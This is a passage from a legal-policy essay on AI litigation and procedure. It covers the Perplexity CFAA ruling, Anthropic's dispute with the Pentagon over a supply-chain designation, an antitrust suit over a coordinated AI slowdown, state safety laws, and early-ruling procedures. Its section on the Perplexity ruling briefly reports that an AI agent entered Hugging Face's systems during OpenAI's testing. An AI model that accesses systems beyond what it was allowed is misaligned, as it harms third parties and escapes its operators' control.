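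The court based this result on how the software works, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for using the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook.

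Because the case was at an early stage, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win. They also found little evidence that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm while the suit continued, so Perplexity can keep operating for now, though it has no final judgment in its favour. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity had broken Amazon's terms of service or committed some other civil wrong. They said that a company might itself be responsible if its agent had more autonomy or if its servers contacted the website directly.

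The ruling does not clear OpenAI or Anthropic. No outside customer asked an agent to enter Hugging Face, and OpenAI was running the test itself. If a tool cannot be what accesses a computer, the company using the tool is the obvious party to hold responsible. A plaintiff would still have to prove intent. An ordinary negligence claim does not require intent, but courts often refuse damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, which may include the cost of investigating an intrusion. A company whose systems an agent has entered might therefore lose money without having a clear legal claim to recover it.

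Agents differ in how much they decide for themselves and in how they connect to other systems, so more cases would bring new information. That is a good reason not to extend the Perplexity ruling to every agent. Waiting also has a drawback, because developers will design around the ruling. A company can reduce its legal risk by sending an agent's traffic through the customer's computer, without making the agent any safer. Congress could amend the federal statute, and California's courts could reject the Ninth Circuit's reading of a similar state law. Meanwhile, the ruling provides clear guidance for makers of shopping assistants but very little for a laboratory that needs to know its duties when it tests an agent that can hack.

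### A locked account

A court can sometimes reduce a danger before deciding who is legally responsible for it, as the San Francisco judge did in the suit over the alleged stalker's ChatGPT account. OpenAI suspended the account on 8 April 2026, and the man's former girlfriend sued the next day. According to Bloomberg Government, Judge Harold Kahn issued an order on 13 April that would last until a hearing on 6 May. The threat seemed urgent. The man had faced four felony counts over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, but a court found him incompetent to stand trial. According to her complaint, a mental health facility then released him because of a procedural failure by the state.

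Kahn's order only required OpenAI to continue a suspension it had already chosen, and he could issue it without deciding whether OpenAI owed the plaintiff a duty or whether ChatGPT was a product. A mistaken order would have harmed the company very little, and he could have corrected it within weeks, but a mistaken refusal might have contributed to an attack. On those facts, he had no reason to wait for other courts, since he would have learned little from similar suits about what this man might do.

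The same features limit the order's use as guidance for others. It sets no precedent and doesn't establish how serious a warning must be before a developer should lock an account. It also leaves open whether the company must look for new accounts the user creates. The man's chat logs may help a later court decide whether the company should have acted sooner. A permanent ban would need a fuller hearing, because it would affect a user's access to information and speech as well as the company's business.

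### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government may also use its powers against a developer, and courts then have to judge officials' claims about danger to national security. Anthropic let the US military use Claude for most purposes, but its contract terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under one of them, a 2018 law on federal purchasing, so on 9 March Anthropic sued both there and in a federal trial court in California.

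The two courts disagreed first about temporary relief. In late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures she could review, and on 2 April the government gave notice that it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

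The two courts' final rulings, a month apart, also went opposite ways. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government, in an opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length.

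| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Does openly refusing certain uses count? | No, because the statute targets covert acts | Yes, because the company's motive does not matter |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the military had deployed it, and through updates no more than many other suppliers | Yes, through the training of each new version |
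| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes, because urgency justified hearing from the company afterwards |

The first two disagreements come mostly from the wording of the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts' views on speech are harder to reconcile, because both courts were explaining the same decision by the same officials. Lin relied on signs that the stated reason was a pretext. For example, the day after the designation became final, an under secretary who had called Anthropic a threat emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

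The case also complicates the argument that an early ruling must rest on poor evidence. On 17 March, the government told Lin that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. In its next declaration, a week later, the government no longer made that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The suit tested an important factual claim within a month. But the courts still disagreed about how much the risk from updates mattered, and more time would probably not have settled that. The majority thought judges should defer to the department on national security, while Lin found no reason to suspect sabotage, no matter how much she deferred.

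Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, read the 2018 law as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors. The majority answered that the military must be able to depend on its software, whatever the supplier's intentions. That concern is reasonable, but it would also justify buying from someone else, which Lin's ruling allows. The designation goes further by restricting what other contractors may use.

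Waiting for other circuits to consider the question makes little sense for the 2018 law. Congress sent every challenge to one court, so a higher court will never have competing readings to compare. Delay also does clear harm. Lin accepted unrebutted evidence that the measures before her would reduce Anthropic's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they took effect. The Pentagon had given itself at most 180 days from 6 March to remove the company's products, and that period ended before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Meanwhile, other developers may accept "any lawful use" terms to avoid the same treatment. If most of them do, the government will in practice have a rule against safety limits in military contracts, whatever the courts eventually decide.

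A mistake would be easier to correct in this case than in many others. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Supreme Court could also take the case, and Congress could rewrite the definition. Both courts ruled within seven months of the first filing, far faster than in the copyright suits. Wilf-Townsend pointed out in May that a slow case without an injunction would have been "a sustained wound" for Anthropic. The company won an injunction in only one court, so it got part of the protection he had in mind.

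### The suit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety work could keep up. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

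The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves, so the judge may begin by asking whether the companies agreed to anything. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors alone is not enough. Four executives praising the same idea in public might show a commitment to act together, or only a shared opinion.

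If the companies did reach an agreement, their safety motive may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and told them to take that argument to Congress. Courts have been more willing to let competitors agree on technical safety standards. An agreement to run the same tests before a release would therefore be easier to defend than an agreement to release models more slowly.

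A broad early ruling in either direction could do serious damage. If a court wrongly approved the agreement, subscribers might pay too much, and the largest companies might use safety as an excuse to hold back competition. Slower progress could also delay useful products, including medicines. Damages could compensate for some of that harm. If a court wrongly prohibited all coordination, competition might push companies to take risks that each would have preferred to avoid, and damages could not undo a catastrophe. This difference favours allowing coordination only if a private slowdown would reduce the danger. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving safety to private agreements is itself dangerous.

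Waiting for more suits would help little, because other subscribers would be suing over the same essay and the same replies. Leaving the question open could also discourage lawful safety talks, since successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their losses. But if a court dismissed the case only for lack of an agreement, the companies still would not know what they may agree to next. Amodei asked for the US government to mediate safety talks or at least enable them. The Justice Department can already state in a business review letter whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. Such a letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, but Congress could pass an exemption that does.

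As temporary relief, a judge could order the companies to stop coordinating but could hardly order them to develop AI faster. An order to stop coordinating would need an exception letting the companies warn one another about dangerous flaws, since blocking those warnings would be risky.

### State safety laws and a federal draft

Legislatures can require precautions before an accident and so avoid the problem of standing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law covers risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. No court appears to have ruled on either one.

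The first major case may well concern free speech, because both laws require companies to publish or report information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that having to publish a plan for catastrophic risk also forces it to state an opinion. California could answer that the public needs to know which tests a company runs and whether it follows its own plan. A court could decide that question before any catastrophe, since the duty to publish already applies. It should rule on each duty separately. If it struck down the whole law because one report called for an opinion, it would also end the incident reports, which are the best substitute for a series of lawsuits about rare events.

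These reports will help judges less than they might, because California keeps them confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, for breaking the disclosure rules, so private suits will not produce a range of rulings on them. An injured person could still use a company's published plan as evidence of negligence, by showing that the company promised a precaution and failed to take it.

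The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A company in Hugging Face's position might then have a claim without proving that anyone at the developer meant to break in, which would close much of the gap in the hacking statute. The draft would also leave stronger state laws in place. Courts would still have to decide which actions count as unintended and what losses the developer caused, and developers would still be unable to pay for the largest disasters.

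## Procedures for ruling quickly on narrow questions

Whether or not Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, judges already have procedures for separating one question from the rest of a lawsuit and answering it early. These procedures let a court rule quickly and narrowly, although many of these rulings bind only the parties.

| Procedure | Who must agree to it | Whom the answer binds |
|---|---|---|
| Early summary judgment on one issue | The trial judge | The parties |
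| Appeal before final judgment | The trial judge and the appeals court | Federal courts in the circuit, if the opinion is published |
| Certified question to a state's highest court | The federal court that asks and the state court that answers | Every court applying that state's law |
| Expedited trial | The trial judge | The parties |
| Test trial | The judge in charge of the coordinated suits | The parties to that trial |

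### Summary judgment and early appeals

A party can ask for summary judgment early in a federal suit and limit the request to one issue. The judge can then have both sides exchange the evidence on that issue first. In *Bartz*, the authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and Anthropic asked for a ruling on fair use before Judge Alsup had decided whether the authors could represent a larger class. Alsup ruled ten months after the suit began. In the *Times* suit against OpenAI, the parties spent years exchanging evidence on many issues before they asked for a ruling on fair use.

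This procedure fails when the issue depends on facts that one side hasn't yet been able to examine, so it does not suit the question of whether a safer design was feasible. It suits the product question fairly well, because the parties could agree in writing on how a chatbot app reaches its users, much as the parties in *Reno* agreed on most of the facts about the internet.

A trial judge can make it possible to get a binding answer before the case ends by certifying her order for immediate appeal under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b). The party that wants to appeal then has ten days to petition the appeals court. The suit continues in the meantime unless a judge pauses it. Both courts have to agree to the appeal, even if the parties already agree to it. The Sixth Circuit (2022) refused an unopposed petition, explaining that parties cannot "concede their way to appellate review".

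Appeals courts often refuse to hear early appeals. Texas state courts have a similar procedure, and the Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee's *Subcommittee report re permissive appeals* (2023) cites an analysis of about 129 petitions filed there between February 2019 and June 2022. The appeals courts granted about 35 of them, or 27 percent. An early appeal can also be slow. In *Ross*, the Third Circuit affirmed Judge Bibas more than 19 months after he ruled.

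Some lawyers have proposed letting parties in large coordinated cases appeal early without the trial judge's approval. The law firm Seeger Salvas & Devine (2019) opposed this in a letter to the federal judiciary's rules staff, arguing that Congress had considered and rejected removing the trial judge from the decision. The trial judge knows best whether an appeal would help her own case. But under the statute she considers only whether it would end that case sooner, not how much a binding answer would help the judges and families in hundreds of similar suits. That wider benefit is the main reason to want an early appeal on a question about AI.

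### Asking a state's highest court

A federal appeals court can send a question of state law about products to the state's highest court instead of guessing how the state's judges would answer it. The state court may accept or decline the question. If it accepts, the parties argue the question there, and the federal court applies the answer.

*McMillan v. Amazon* combined this procedure with an early appeal. A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that a third party had sold through Amazon's website, and the family sued Amazon under Texas product liability law. In January 2020, a federal trial judge held that Amazon could be liable as a seller, and the Fifth Circuit agreed to hear an immediate appeal. In December, it sent the question to the Texas Supreme Court, which answered in June 2021 that Amazon was not the seller when the third party kept title to the goods. That answer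 applied statewide and came about 17 months after the trial judge's ruling.

In June 2020, the Third Circuit asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court a similar question about Amazon, but the parties settled before the court answered.

A state court can also decline to answer a federal court's question. In a Tennessee case, a federal trial judge asked the state's Supreme Court whether a cap on punitive damages was constitutional. The court refused to answer after seven months. The Sixth Circuit had to guess at the answer, and it held the cap invalid. Nearly five years later, Tennessee's trial courts were still applying the cap, and the state's Supreme Court had indicated in another case that it disagreed with the Sixth Circuit. Federal and state judges in Tennessee were therefore following different rules.

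Florida and California, where many of the chatbot suits are, let federal appeals courts send questions of state law to their supreme courts, but not federal trial judges. Conway therefore could not have asked Florida's Supreme Court whether Character Technologies' app was a product. She would first have had to certify her order for appeal so that the federal appeals court could ask, and she declined to do so.

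### Faster trials and test trials

*Musk v. OpenAI* shows that an expedited trial can save a lot of time but may settle little. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable mission by turning it into a profit-making company. He first sued in March 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to pause OpenAI's restructuring but offered a fast trial, and in April 2025 she set it for the following spring (Tong, 2025, *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year*).

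The jury in Musk's federal suit against OpenAI returned its verdict on 18 May 2026, about 21 months after the suit began. The median in that district for cases that end during trial is almost 37 months. But OpenAI had already completed its restructuring in October 2025. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jurors heard three weeks of testimony, deliberated for two hours, and found only that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes that the verdict form shows no answer on the actual allegations.

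A faster schedule therefore produced no ruling on what OpenAI owed its donors. Gonzalez Rogers could have held a separate trial on the time limit, which might have ended the case sooner, but witnesses would still have had to explain what Musk knew and when. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge said that the time limit was a factual issue and that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, so an appeal is unlikely to settle many legal questions either.

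Test trials, which lawyers call bellwethers, instead produce verdicts that the parties in similar suits use to estimate what their own cases are worth. The judge in a coordinated proceeding has plaintiffs fill out questionnaires about their claims. The two sides usually propose cases they consider typical, and the judge picks a few for full preparation and trial. This can take years. The federal social media suits came before one judge in October 2022, and the first trial did not open until August 2026.

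A handful of verdicts is also weaker evidence about juries than people tend to assume. If plaintiffs won four of five randomly chosen test trials, their win rate across all the suits could still plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. And test trials are seldom a random sample, because each side proposes its strongest cases and a company can settle the ones it expects to lose.

Wilf-Townsend observes that the social media verdicts could influence thousands of other claims, and Meta's $17 billion settlement suggests that they did. That influence came through the price of settling, and the verdicts created no precedent. For chatbots, test trials would be most useful for deciding whether a design was defective and caused harm, which are questions for juries, but they are a slow way to find out whether a chatbot is a product.

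### Consulting the lower courts

Coenen and Davis propose a way for the Supreme Court to learn from other judges without waiting for more lawsuits. Once the justices agreed to hear a case, they would send its legal question to several lower courts, which would give nonbinding written answers while the case was pending. Ordinary percolation depends on suitable cases arriving and not settling. Under this proposal, the justices could choose which courts to ask and get the answers at about the same time.

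In Clark and Kastellec's model, having courts answer at the same time would greatly reduce k, the loss from waiting for each further opinion. It would also discourage copying, because the courts could not follow one another's answers. They might still read the same briefs and make the same mistake.

Coenen and Davis assume that Congress would have to authorize the procedure. They anticipate the objection that the Constitution bars federal judges from giving advisory opinions, and they reply that judges already write concurrences and dissents that bind no one. They accept that the procedure could not show how a rule works in practice or how a question looks under different facts. This is a serious limit for AI cases. For example, judges deciding whether chatbot output is speech mostly lack evidence about how developers shape what a model writes, and a survey of judges would not supply it.

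Another of their proposals would need no statute. When the justices turn down a case so that lower courts can consider the issue, they should say what they hope to learn, and then say whether they learned it when they rule on the issue later.

### European and British alternatives

The European Union has a direct route from a trial court to its highest court. A national judge who is unsure what EU law means can pause the case and send questions to the Court of Justice. The parties, the European Commission and the member states can all submit arguments, and in important cases an Advocate General, a legal adviser to the Court, publishes an opinion. The Court's answer binds judges throughout the EU. In recent years the process has averaged around 17 months.

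The Court's first case on generative AI has taken longer. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of the publisher's news articles. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, the Hungarian court sent its questions on 3 April 2025, the Court held a hearing on 10 March 2026, and Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November. The Court had not ruled by late November.

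Two of the four questions concerned training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court not to answer them, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. Szpunar would have the Court rule only on how the chatbot retrieves articles and uses them in its answers, which he thinks may infringe publishers' rights. Minimalists recommend this kind of narrow ruling. But he still discussed training at length, and warned that some of his views were provisional. Developers will surely read those pages as a forecast, as Justice Scalia predicted lower courts would read the remarks in *Quon*.

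A reference can reach the top court before anyone has established the facts. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, called this one "factually murky" and urged caution. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) counts 34 assumptions about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. One is that publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. If the Court adopts that assumption and it proves wrong, the error will apply in all 27 EU countries.

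England's financial markets test case scheme lets parties ask the High Court to settle a point of law of general importance to a market, even if they have no live dispute with each other. The best-known example came during the pandemic, when insurers refused to pay businesses that had to close. In June 2020, the Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, brought a case against eight insurers over a sample of 21 policy wordings. The outcome could affect about 370,000 policyholders. The High Court ruled in September and the Supreme Court in January 2021, seven months after the case began.

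The case moved quickly because it was mostly about the meaning of written contracts, and the parties had agreed or assumed the facts. The regulator also argued on behalf of policyholders who could not have afforded the case themselves. In an American equivalent, a court could decide whether an app with certain features is a product, with a state attorney general arguing on behalf of users. Federal courts could not hear such a case without a real dispute, but a few state high courts can advise their legislatures without one. The justices of Massachusetts's highest court do this on important questions, though their advice is not binding.

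Britain has also tried issuing guidance without a case. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that promotes English law for new technology, set up a committee on AI harms in December 2024, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. It consulted on a draft and published its final statement on 7 July 2026, about 19 months later. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarizes the conclusion that existing contract and negligence law can handle most claims. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for its actions as an employer is for an employee's. But a hospital may be liable if AI harms a patient it had a duty to protect, even if the hospital used the AI carefully.

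According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the statement concluded that most chatbots fall outside Britain's 1987 law on strict product liability because they are unlikely to count as "goods". The EU's new directive, by contrast, covers software. The statement does not bind judges, but English courts have cited the taskforce's earlier work. In December 2019, a High Court judge relied on the taskforce's statement about cryptoassets within a month of its publication.

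Such a statement is quick to produce and costs the public little, and a court can depart from it without overruling anything. But its errors are less likely to be caught than a judgment's, because no opposing party tests its reasoning against evidence. If companies and insurers treat the view on chatbots as settled, it could become the rule in practice before any injured person has argued the point. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024 and could give state judges similar guidance.

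### Tribunals, safe harbours and agency rules

Dominguez Braswell (2025), a federal magistrate judge, suggests in *Law at the speed of innovation* that these disputes could go to a specialist tribunal instead of ordinary courts. Its members would understand how AI systems work and where they fail. As a precedent, she points to the commission that has decided disputes over workplace safety citations since the 1970s. She also considers a tribunal that would hear private disputes by consent, and one that would give courts non-binding answers to technical questions.

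The workplace model needs an agency with safety rules to enforce, and Congress has created neither for AI. Congress also could not easily move injury claims into that model, because the Constitution guarantees a jury in most federal suits for damages. A tribunal that hears cases by consent would resemble arbitration, which can be fast but sets no precedent. The advisory version is the most practical, and judges can already do something close to it by appointing their own experts. Under all these designs, fewer independent judges would consider each question. The Federal Circuit, a specialized court, upheld patents on isolated genes twice before the Supreme Court corrected it in *Myriad*.

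Statutory safe harbours protect companies that take specified precautions. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one for developers of AI tools used by professionals, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. Congress has not passed it. A safe harbour gives an engineer clearer guidance than almost any judgment could, but lawmakers have to know which precautions work. They may know enough about age checks, but they know much less about how a chatbot should respond to a delusional user. If the standard became outdated, a company that had met it would have little reason to do better. An expiry date would force the legislature to revisit the standard.

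An agency can demand test results from every developer, which a court can't do in a single lawsuit, and can revise its rules as models change. But it needs authority from Congress, must publish a draft and consider comments, and will probably have to defend the final rule in court. Judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024. Wilf-Townsend recommends agency rules, safe harbours and outside auditors as alternatives to litigation "or at least complements". For injuries, "complements" is more accurate, because a rule about future conduct doesn't compensate a family that has already lost someone.

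### A sequence for the product question

Suppose a family sues a chatbot company in federal court in Florida over a missing age check. In the table, the trial judge is assumed to work at the same pace as Conway did, and the higher courts at the same pace as they did in *McMillan*.

| Months after the complaint | Product question | Evidence, at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | The parties agree on how the app works, and the judge decides only whether it is a product for claims about its features | The company preserves design records and chat logs |
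| 6–17 | The judge certifies the order, and the Eleventh Circuit accepts the appeal and sends the question to Florida's Supreme Court | The parties exchange documents on age checks, testing and the cause of death |
| 17–23 | Florida's Supreme Court answers | Experts testify under oath, and the parties prepare for trial |
| From 24 | Every court in Florida applies the answer | The trial begins |

The two columns can proceed at the same time because negligence claims need most of the same evidence whatever the answer to the product question. That answer would arrive at about the time the case would reach trial anyway, since the median time to trial in the Middle District of Florida is 24 months. The ordinary route, a trial and then an appeal, would take over a year longer and end with a federal court predicting state law.

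California could get an early appellate ruling in fewer steps. State law allows Judge Schulman to say in an order that the product question is controlling and open to real disagreement. A party could then ask the Court of Appeal to take up the question immediately, and test cases could go forward in San Francisco while that court considered it.

The Florida sequence is weak because every step has to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trial judge certifies the question half the time, the appeals court accepts half of those appeals, the state court answers 80 percent of the questions it receives, and 70 percent of cases survive that long without settling. One suit then has a 14 percent chance of producing a binding answer. Five such suits in five states would have a 53 percent chance of producing at least one, if their chances were independent. Their chances would not be independent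 if all five families had sued the same company, because it could settle with all of them at once.
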